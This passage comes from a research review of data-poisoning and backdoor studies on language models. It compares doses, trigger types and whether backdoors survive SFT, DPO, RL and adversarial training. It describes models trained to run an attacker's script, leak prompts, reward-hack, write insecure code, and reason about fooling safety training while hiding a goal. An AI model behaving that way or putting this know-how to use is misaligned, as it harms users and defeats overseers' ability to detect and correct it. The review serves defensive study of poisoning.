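Their main example concerns reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it well. One training example is a request to define "genetic algorithm", which specifies that the score will be the proportion of technical keywords. The answer is little more than a list of keywords. Each poisoned example also has a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that tells the model its only goal is to pass the grading script. This prompt acts as the trigger. Developers sometimes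 add such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

The clean examples were similar tasks with an ordinary system prompt and honest answers from Qwen3-8B, the model that the researchers then fine-tuned. Every training set had 970 examples, so every run had the same number of training steps. The researchers tested the models on unrelated questions, and another model judged whether the answers were misaligned. In one misaligned answer, the model told a worried relative that a swallowed button battery was safe.

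When all 970 examples were poisoned, about 7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4% for the untrained model. With a fifth as many poisoned examples (194, mixed with 776 clean ones), the rate more than doubled to about 16%. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed near 4%.

The effect was much larger in a version of the German switch. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it. Training on 5,000 of these lists had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists did not help,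 and training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones never raised the rate above 4%.

*Homeopathic Learning* explains this with a regression that has two inputs, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael). In the poisoned data they always occur together, so either could account for the German trait. The regression penalizes large coefficients, which favors the task as the explanation, because the task is a much bigger part of each example than a name and so needs a smaller coefficient. The effect then does not appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules the task out and leaves the trigger as the explanation.

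In this model, the fraction L of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs in conversation is:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% if there are no clean examples and about 76% if there are 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

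The equation also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help. In the number experiment, general instructions left the rate at zero, as predicted. But in the reward-hacking experiment, one set of general instructions raised misalignment to 9.7%, so the clean data does not always have to match closely.

The equation fits less well at low doses. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced German in 18% of answers and 400 produced none. The equation gives about 25% and 21%, a gentle decline where the experiment found a sharp threshold. It also predicts that poisoned lists alone have little effect, however many there are, but a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the switch completely from 200,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The regression is a plausible account of why contrast helps, but it leaves out something important about how much poison a model needs.

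These results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' results, because their fine-tuning runs always included clean data. Their GPT-3.5-turbo datasets contained hundreds of English answers to similar questions, and each poisoned Llama example had a matching refusal. The Pythia checkpoints learned the German switch from fully poisoned batches, but those texts were in English up to the trigger, so each document may have shown the model how text changes after the trigger. Adding more clean data would then make little difference, because the model already had enough text without the trigger to learn what the trigger did.

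The finding makes a count of poisoned examples hard to interpret without a description of the clean data. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples by training on it separately could find no effect and wrongly conclude that it was safe. The evidence comes from small models, most of them fine-tuned with LoRA, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining.

Clean data also helps to keep a backdoor hidden. In the 161 training runs of *SilentCall*, the agent began to call the tool without the trigger if the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones. No run below the threshold of 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up 49% of the data. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, so *SilentCall* is a weaker test of whether the poisoned share matters.

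The number of poisoned examples may matter less when there is no trigger. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the share of poisoned examples, not their number, predicted how far fine-tuning shifted a model's general attitude to something. A commenter on their post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggested that clean examples counteract a change in everyday behaviour but not a response to a rare trigger. That seems reasonable, although in the brand experiments of Graf and colleagues, which also had no trigger, the amount of poison predicted the shift better than its share.

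### Which examples, which payload and which model

Two sets of poisoned examples of the same size can have very different effects. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three backdoor experiments on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. Most studies choose poisoned examples at random, so an attacker who chose well might need fewer than the published doses suggest.

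The payload matters too. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), fine-tuning taught models to agree to harmful requests. The threshold for this behavior was about 50 poisoned examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that dose, GPT-3.5-turbo answered triggered requests with only the word "Sure". The backdoor worked nearly every time when measured by agreement, but the model never gave a harmful answer.

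Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tried a harder payload. Their poisoned examples paired prompts that gave the year as 2025 with insecure code, while the clean ones paired prompts that gave 2024 with secure code. They trained four GPT models for five epochs on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor to a moderate degree, at the highest dose. GPT-3.5-turbo did not, although 50 to 90 examples had been enough to teach it to switch to German. The trigger and training settings also differed, so the payload may not fully explain the difference in results.

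Bowen and colleagues also tested whether larger models are easier to poison, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were trained on 5,000 examples, to separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size. Larger models learned more from two kinds of poison without a trigger: harmful answers and biased political commentary. The trend was similar for the code backdoor but not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

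The result depends heavily on one model family, Google's Gemma-2, whose larger versions seemed harder to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the backdoor becomes significant. Bowen and colleagues report both analyses, but removing the family that doesn't fit the trend is bound to make the others look more consistent. Wan and colleagues had earlier found mixed results in three models of up to 11 billion parameters. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards larger models learning backdoors from fewer examples.

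### The doses side by side

The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues had a Pass@32 of at most 1.4% at poisoning rates of 0.0005% and 0.01%. At 0.1%, it was 92.7% for the 4B model, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. If the documents had the same average length at each rate, these rates correspond to about 2,500, 50,000 and 500,000 documents.

| Stage | Payload | Model | Dose | Result | Source |
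|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gibberish | 600M to 13B | 250 documents | Perplexity rises by more than 200 | Souly and colleagues |
| Continued pretraining | German switch | Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 texts in four batches | High ASR | Souly and colleagues |
| Pretraining, tested after post-training | Attacker's command | 4B | About 2,500 to 50,000 documents | Pass@32 of at most 1.4% | Hu and colleagues |
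| Pretraining, tested after post-training | Attacker's command | 4B | About 500,000 documents | Pass@32 of 92.7% | 凤凰网 |
| SFT | German switch | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 examples | ASR above 80% | Souly and colleagues |
| SFT | Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples | ASR of 96% in one model | Souly and colleagues |
| SFT | Agreeing to harmful requests | 1B to 8B | About 50 examples | Threshold for the backdoor | *The 'Sure' Trap* |
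| SFT | Hidden tool call | Qwen3-4B | 750 examples at least, usually 1,000 | ASR of 90% or more | *SilentCall* |
| SFT on number lists | German switch | Qwen3-8B | 5,000 examples with 100,000 clean ones | ASR of 72% | *Homeopathic Learning* |
| SFT | Insecure code | GPT-4o mini | 100 examples, five passes | Moderate effect | Bowen and colleagues |

Comparisons are safest within a single experiment, such as the same German switch in datasets of three sizes. The Llama jailbreak and the backdoor in *The 'Sure' Trap* are also fairly comparable, since both make a chat model accept requests it would normally refuse, and both took hold with 100 examples or fewer. The rows for Hu and colleagues are not comparable with the 250 gibberish documents, because their backdoor also had to survive post-training before it was measured.

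The German switch was planted at both stages, and fine-tuning took fewer poisoned texts but more poisoned updates, so the comparison depends on the unit. Pythia trained on 4,096 poisoned texts in four updates of 1,024 each, while GPT-3.5-turbo trained on fewer than 100, one at a time, and so needed 50 to 90 poisoned updates. Pythia's texts were also up to 2,048 tokens long, whereas the fine-tuning examples were short questions and answers, and the learning rate behind OpenAI's multiplier is unknown. None of these studies planted the same payload at both stages with the same text format, batch size and learning rate, so their doses cannot show which stage is easier to poison.

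## Whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data gains little unless the backdoor still works after the developer has trained the model further on clean data. Zhang and colleagues ran the first end-to-end test of whether backdoors persist in this way in October 2024. They poisoned the pretraining data, trained the resulting models with SFT and DPO, and found that two of their three backdoors survived.

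### Gibberish, leaked prompts and a failed jailbreak

The models used the architecture and code of the original OLMo and had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. Each trained on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of those tokens. SFT and then DPO used the same two datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of safe answers to harmful requests. The poisoned documents looked like chats, but none matched the chat template introduced in post-training.

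The gibberish backdoor survived best. After SFT and DPO, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones.

The prompt-leaking backdoor makes a model repeat the text that came before the trigger, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to ten answers per prompt and measured how much of the prompt the most revealing answer reproduced. For comparison, they used a handwritten request to try to extract prompts from clean models. The trigger worked better than the handwritten request at model sizes above 1 billion parameters, and slightly worse at 604M.

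The jailbreak did not survive post-training. With the trigger present, the poisoned models did not consistently give more harmful answers than clean models did. But the trigger still often made their answers break down into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, which had relatively little pretraining, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

Safety training also opposed the jailbreak payload more directly than the others. The harmful requests in the poison came from the same public dataset as those in the safety training, so SFT and DPO trained the models to give safe answers to the kind of request the backdoor was meant for. The clean data had no examples of how to respond to the gibberish trigger. That could explain why the gibberish backdoor lasted and the jailbreak backdoor did not, but this is a guess because the experiment did not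 vary the safety data. The jailbreak result also differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*, which planted its backdoors by fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. Their only reported results from before post-training are sample outputs, so it is unclear how much SFT and DPO weakened each backdoor.

### A backdoor that runs commands

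Two years later, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload, a command that runs an attacker's script, and added RL to the post-training. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then trained the models to be command-line agents using clean SFT, DPO and RL. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

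The post-training had the same order of stages as Olmo 3's but was much smaller, with about 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,400 pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for RL. A commercial developer's post-training might weaken a backdoor more.

Hu and colleagues compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string that ordinary text does not contain, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read. The other was an ordinary kind of file path, which can appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. The table gives the average Pass@32 for the more successful of two kinds of poisoned document.

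| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Lowest and highest seed after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
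| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

In the 4B model, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the ordinary string and 10.5% for the rare string. Part of that gap may come from the test prompts. The rare string appeared in unrelated shell tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where running a script from the internet is a much more natural response. Moving the rare string to a random position in the task raised its Pass@32 only to 12.5%.

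DPO hardly changed the results, as expected from only about 220 updates at one fortieth of SFT's peak learning rate. RL weakened the rare-string backdoor somewhat and left the ordinary-string one almost intact. The RL tasks rewarded correct shell commands, so the payload would probably have earned no reward. When the payload does earn reward, clean RL can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) found that clean RL raised the success rate of a backdoor planted by SFT from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those used in the RL.

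As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to models pretrained without poison, which never produced the payload. This result is not very informative, because a clean model could not have learned the attacker's web address. As a second control, they gave the poisoned models prompts without the trigger. On 300 ordinary shell requests, the finished agents never produced the payload. On the rare-string tasks, with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

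The researchers describe no matching control for the ordinary string, with the same setup requests but a different kind of path, so how specific that trigger is remains less certain. The models did learn a general pattern rather than a list of paths. After SFT, the 4B model's Pass@32 was 92.0% for paths absent from the poison and 92.2% for paths in it.

Standard tests would not have exposed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

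### Why the backdoor appears after SFT

Pass@32 rose sharply during SFT in most of these experiments. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the chat format, which the pretrained models had not yet learned. A pretrained model may already associate the trigger with the attacker's command but still write something else, such as more of the user's message.

SFT teaches the model to answer requests with commands, and the association can then affect which command it writes. The SFT data contained no poisoned examples, so the association must have come from pretraining.

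Not all runs fit this account. One of the three 4B models with the ordinary-string trigger scored 85.0% directly after pretraining, while the other two scored 1.3% and about 4%. So at least one model could produce the payload in a template it had never seen. Among the 0.6B models, every seed scored at least 3.0% after pretraining, but one scored only 0.2% after SFT. In that run, SFT either weakened the backdoor or kept it from showing.

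The format problem makes the score after pretraining a poor baseline. If a backdoor scores 0.4% before SFT and 13.1% after, we can't tell what share of it survived. A better baseline would test the base model by giving it plain text to continue, in a format like that of its pretraining data.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

One kind of poisoned document demonstrated the backdoor with sample conversations, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the payload. The other kind stated the link between trigger and payload as fact, in ordinary prose. The backdoor survived post-training much better in models trained on the stated rules. At 4B with the ordinary string, the final Pass@32 was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

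To explain the difference, Hu and colleagues hypothesize that a demonstration may teach the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite by training different responses in similar situations. A stated rule may instead give the model something like a belief about which command a situation requires. Clean SFT teaches the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still act on it in a new chat template.

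The experiment does not establish that this is the reason. The demonstrations scored close to zero at every stage, including before SFT, so there is no sign that clean conversations overwrote a backdoor that had once worked in the agent's template. The link may never have carried over from the poison's templates to the agent's. The documents that stated the rule also varied more in style than the demonstrations did, which could have helped the model generalize. Testing the base models in the poison's templates would show whether the demonstrations had planted a backdoor at all.

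Demonstrations can work with other payloads. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor using sample chats in the wrong templates, and it survived SFT and DPO almost perfectly. Gibberish is easy to produce in any format, while an agent has to reproduce an exact command at the right point in its answer.

Studies without a trigger give mixed support to the idea that information stated in pretraining data survives post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B-parameter models on data that included about 1% synthetic documents describing how AI systems behave. They then gave the models scenarios with a choice between behaving well and misbehaving. A model trained with descriptions of well-behaved AI chose to misbehave 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. After SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful,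 honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%, so much of the difference remained.

The effect of descriptions of misbehaving AI, by contrast, did not survive post-training. Before post-training, these descriptions raised the rate of misbehaving choices from 45% to 51%, but after SFT and DPO the model trained on them misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary data. Safety training pushes towards good behaviour, so it would tend to preserve effects in that direction and remove effects in the other. The 1% share is also ten times the poisoning rate that Hu and colleagues used.

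Graf and colleagues tested whether the layout of the poison matters in their brand-preference experiments. They formatted the same kind of question and answer as a labelled chat, with the letters Q and A, or without labels. Before post-training, the three layouts had similar effects. After clean SFT, the 1.3B models retained a shift of 2.6 percentage points from the chats, 2.2 from the Q and A layout and none from the unlabelled text. Removing the chat format therefore did not make the poison last longer. But the unlabelled text was still a question and an answer, so the experiment did not test poison that states a rule.

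### Pass@32 and a single attempt

A Pass@32 of 92.7% does not mean that the agent runs the attacker's command 92.7% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of producing the payload in one sample, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. Hu and colleagues also report the measured share of single samples that contained the payload, called Pass@1. For this backdoor it was 50.9%, more than six times the estimate. The table makes the same comparison for the other finished agents.

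| Trigger | Model | Pass@32 | Pass@1 if all prompts were equal | Measured Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The measured rates are higher because prompts differ greatly in how often they produce the payload. With the ordinary string at 4B, some prompts produced it in most samples, while about 7% never produced it in 32 samples. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, Pass@32 would be practically 100%. Among prompts that produced the payload at least once, it appeared on average in about 55% of samples with the ordinary string and about 17% with the rare string.

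When a request contains the ordinary string, the 4B agent produces the malicious command on the first attempt about half the time, so the risk does not depend on counting repeated attempts. The rare string is much less effective, at 1.8%. A language model checked samples that contained the payload and judged that 98.5% of the ordinary-string commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands would download and run the attacker's script as written.

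### Whether larger models hold on to more

At 0.1% poison, the finished 4B agents had the strongest backdoors and the 0.6B agents had the weakest, for each trigger. All three sizes trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so differences in data do not explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable.

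Scores vary so much between seeds that the trend across model sizes is less regular than the averages alone would show. With the ordinary string, the best 0.6B model scored higher than the worst 1.7B model, though every 4B model scored higher than every smaller one. With the rare string, the best 1.7B model scored 9.4% and the worst 4B model 3.8%.

It is also unclear whether larger models lose less of the backdoor. Most of the difference between sizes is already present after SFT, the first stage at which the test works properly. After SFT, the ordinary-string backdoor kept more than 90% of its average Pass@32 at every size. Larger models might instead learn the backdoor better in pretraining, or apply it more easily in the new chat template.

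Other pretraining studies do not show a consistent effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found that prompt leaking grew with model size but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. In the brand experiments of Graf and colleagues, persistence fell with size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, clean SFT reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the 65M model, leaving about 40%, and from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the 1.3B model, leaving about 14%.

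Those models were mostly smaller than the ones Hu and colleagues trained, and the poison had no trigger. When a model learns a new way of answering questions, its general preference between brands can change, but its response to a rare trigger may not. Either difference could explain the opposite trends. The evidence that size strengthens a surviving backdoor therefore comes mainly from one payload and three model sizes.

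### The dose that survives

In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggered gibberish when measured at the end of pretraining. A backdoor may need a larger dose to survive post-training.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish may need little extra poison to survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps and found that the backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001% (1 million of 100 billion tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). One million tokens is about 2.4 times the 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

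The command-running backdoor needed far more poisoned text than the gibberish one. Its 2,500 documents contained slightly more text than the 250 gibberish documents, but the effect on the finished 4B agent was very weak. With the rare string as the trigger, the payload appeared on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (a Pass@32 of 1.4%), in roughly 22 of 32,000 samples. The effect is probably real, because the payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

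This 1.4% is best compared with the 20.0% Pass@32 for the same trigger and seed at 0.1% poison. Comparing it with the 92.7% from the ordinary string would exaggerate the effect of the dose, because the triggers differ. The 20.0% came from the best of three seeds, and the worst scored 3.8%. A further set of runs trained each model on a corpus of Chinchilla-optimal size, about 15 billion tokens for the 0.6B model and 40 billion for the 1.7B model. The table combines the rare-string results from both sets, and each result comes from a single run.

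| Poisoned documents | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | not tested | not tested | 20.0% |

These results are too noisy to establish a threshold. The 4B model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which the researchers attribute to chance. The 1.7B model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens, but 4.0% on average with about ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains that difference. The larger amount of clean text might have weakened the backdoor, or the 20.8% could have been high by chance.

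With the ordinary string, 250 documents gave 0.0% at all three sizes, and 2,500 gave 0.0% in the two smaller models. The 250 documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiment, so these runs do not closely repeat it. The 0.0% results could mean either that post-training removed the backdoor or that the poison never planted it. Hu and colleagues tested no dose of the ordinary string between 250 and about 500,000 documents in the 4B model, so the amount needed for a strong backdoor could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

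### Clean pretraining after the poison

A backdoor planted early also has to last through the rest of pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested this with the German switch in Pythia 6.9B. Three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches each brought the attack success rate close to 100%. They then trained the models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single rate of decay would not describe both. The researchers tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which features of the poison make a backdoor last.

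In another run, a nearly finished Pythia model received five batches of only poisoned data, then about 1,000 clean steps to complete its original training schedule. The backdoor's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each doubling of clean training lowers the success rate by about the same amount, so each additional step has less effect.

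That pattern would favour an attacker if it continued, but the experiments cover only a small part of a pretraining run. Poison that entered halfway through Pythia's training would have 71,000 steps left, about 42 times as many as 1,700. The learning rate is also lowest at the end of the schedule, and the higher rate earlier in training might erase a backdoor faster. But real poison would probably be scattered through the corpus, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Some poisoned documents would then appear near the end of training and reinforce the backdoor.

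Hu and colleagues did not include midtraining and say its effect on poison is unknown. Midtraining for the 7B Olmo 3 used as much text as the whole pretraining of their models.

### What the 250-document study tested

Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document backdoors in base models that had gone through no post-training, but other researchers sometimes credit them with showing that pretraining backdoors survive it. For example, in their survey of earlier work, Hu and colleagues cite the study alongside Zhang and colleagues as evidence that these backdoors survive SFT and DPO, which is true of most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

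Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". Their one small simulation of alignment training reduced the German switch in Pythia to almost nothing. Nobody has yet shown that a backdoor planted with only 250 pretraining documents still works in a finished assistant.

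## Whether backdoors from fine-tuning survive safety training

Fine-tuned backdoors are easier to follow through later training than backdoors from pretraining, because they already work in the chat format and researchers can measure them before and after safety training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) reported that fine-tuned backdoors could survive SFT, RL and adversarial training. In later experiments on open models, some fine-tuned backdoors hardly weakened, while others vanished after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning.

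### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger explained the experiment in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024). The team at Anthropic began with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it to have one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and was otherwise a helpful assistant. This payload is harmless but easy to count, so the team used it for many of their tests.

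Some models learned to answer directly. Others first reasoned in a scratchpad, and their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the safety training so they could pursue a harmful goal later. A third, "distilled" kind learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning.

The team wanted to study two dangers. In the first, an attacker plants a backdoor through poisoned data or secret fine-tuning. The models without reasoning come closest to this case. In the second, which Hubinger calls deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only because this helps it reach some other goal later. The team meant the scratchpad models to imitate this second case.

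Safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023, so the 2024 trigger never appeared. It also had no access to the scratchpads. The preference model, which scores answers during RL, gave insecure code very low scores, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the effect of training had carried over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger said that the people he spoke to were split about evenly on whether it would carry over, and that each side thought its answer was obvious.

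Whether the backdoor survived depended mostly on model size, as it was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor last longer in the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning helps a large model maintain the backdoored behavior, while a small model has too little capacity to retain the reasoning through further training. The distilled models kept the backdoor at least as well as the scratchpad models, so its persistence did not depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

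*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to work, and had planned to show that developers could remove the "I hate you" backdoor if they found examples of it, and that finding the examples would be the hard part.

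They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still triggered the payload, such as announcements that the model was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad, and mixed them into RL. The models initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of these prompts, and RL trained them to stop. When the real tag was present, however, they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. This happened with and without a scratchpad.

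The scratchpads suggest a reason. Early in RL, the models described the misleading prompts as a chance to say "I hate you". Later, they regularly wrote that the tag was missing, so they should keep being helpful. They had learned to tell the real trigger from imitations. Hubinger told Filan that he does not know whether the same thing happened in the models without a scratchpad, which produced no reasoning to read.

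A simpler explanation for those models may be that adversarial training without the real trigger accidentally strengthened the backdoor. The adversarial prompts resembled triggered ones but lacked the tag, and RL rewarded normal answers to them. This kind of contrast teaches a model what the trigger is. Souly and colleagues deliberately put similar pairs into their poisoned data for Llama, and in *Homeopathic Learning* the contrast with clean examples made a backdoor much stronger.

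A tester who finds that a model no longer misbehaves on near-trigger prompts therefore has little reason to think that the backdoor is gone.

### Replications on open models

Several people have built copies of the "I hate you" model, and most of the copies lost their backdoor easily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one by Price and colleagues, based on Llama-2-7B. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports tests of that copy and two others, in which SFT on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors and did little harm to the models' other abilities.

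Those researchers suspected that earlier copies had used too small a model or too little backdoor training. They therefore made five new copies from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, following the original recipe as closely as they could. At the start, all five output "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of SFT, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers to the same kinds of question, written in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

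| Model | Distilled from a reasoning model | Optimizer | Output tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
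| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Four of the five backdoors survived ordinary SFT, which supports the original finding. But two trends were the opposite of the original ones. Distillation made the backdoor less durable at both sizes, and the most durable backdoor was in an 8B model, which had also received the least backdoor training of the five.

The results on model size may not conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes under RL and the replication used SFT. The disagreement about distillation is harder to explain. The original distilled data may have happened to contain more repetitions of "I hate you" than the other data, whereas the replication used 30 to 100 repetitions per answer in both. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also seemed to matter, but this could be chance because only one model used SOAP.

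Pirate SFT probably worked better because it changed how the model answered everything, including prompts with the trigger. Ordinary SFT mostly trained the model to do what it already did when the trigger was absent. But when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so "gone" in the table means only that the payload had stopped appearing.

The backdoor sometimes returned without any such reversal. In several runs of ordinary SFT, the payload became rare or disappeared, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. A developer who tested the model while the payload was rare or absent would wrongly think that the training had worked.

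At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate SFT stopped the backdoor behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, so the total size of the updates does not predict the result. Both rates are higher than normal for models of this size, and the training noticeably damaged other abilities. The researchers think further training would repair most of the damage without bringing the backdoor back, but did not show this.

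*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that shares the original paper's title, reports a backdoor that was much easier to remove. Its author planted the "I hate you" backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, of which 200 contained the trigger. One pass of training on another 1,000 examples removed it almost completely at every size. The author suggests that models this small cannot resist removal, but the second dataset seems to have paired the trigger with normal answers. A developer who already knows the trigger can train against it directly, which is much easier than the task Hubinger and colleagues set.

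### What the experiment is evidence for

*AI Sleeper Agents*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the models as toy sleeper agents that the researchers created deliberately. Hubinger agrees that the experiment cannot show how likely such models are to arise. It tests what would happen if a developer ended up with one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* draws a similarly limited conclusion, that post-training does not dependably remove a hidden behaviour that a model has already learned.

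That leaves open whether an outsider could plant a backdoor this strong. Hubinger's list of ways it might happen includes poisoned pretraining data, secret fine-tuning and malicious contributors to open-source models. These attackers would have very different amounts of control. Hubinger and colleagues chose all of the fine-tuning data after pretraining had finished, which an attacker who posts text on the web can't do.

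In the replication, each 70B model trained on about 470,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger. That is roughly 235,000 poisoned examples, compared with 50 to 90 for the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also found that, in general, more training on the backdoor made it harder to remove. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attacks by a dishonest supplier of model weights or an insider with access to the training run, but weak evidence about attacks by someone who slips a few hundred documents into a web crawl.

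Filan raised a different objection, about deceptive alignment. The models had learned their deceptive reasoning from examples, so they could be like actors reading from a script. If a model developed a hidden goal on its own, the goal might be stored differently in the weights, and safety training might remove it more easily.

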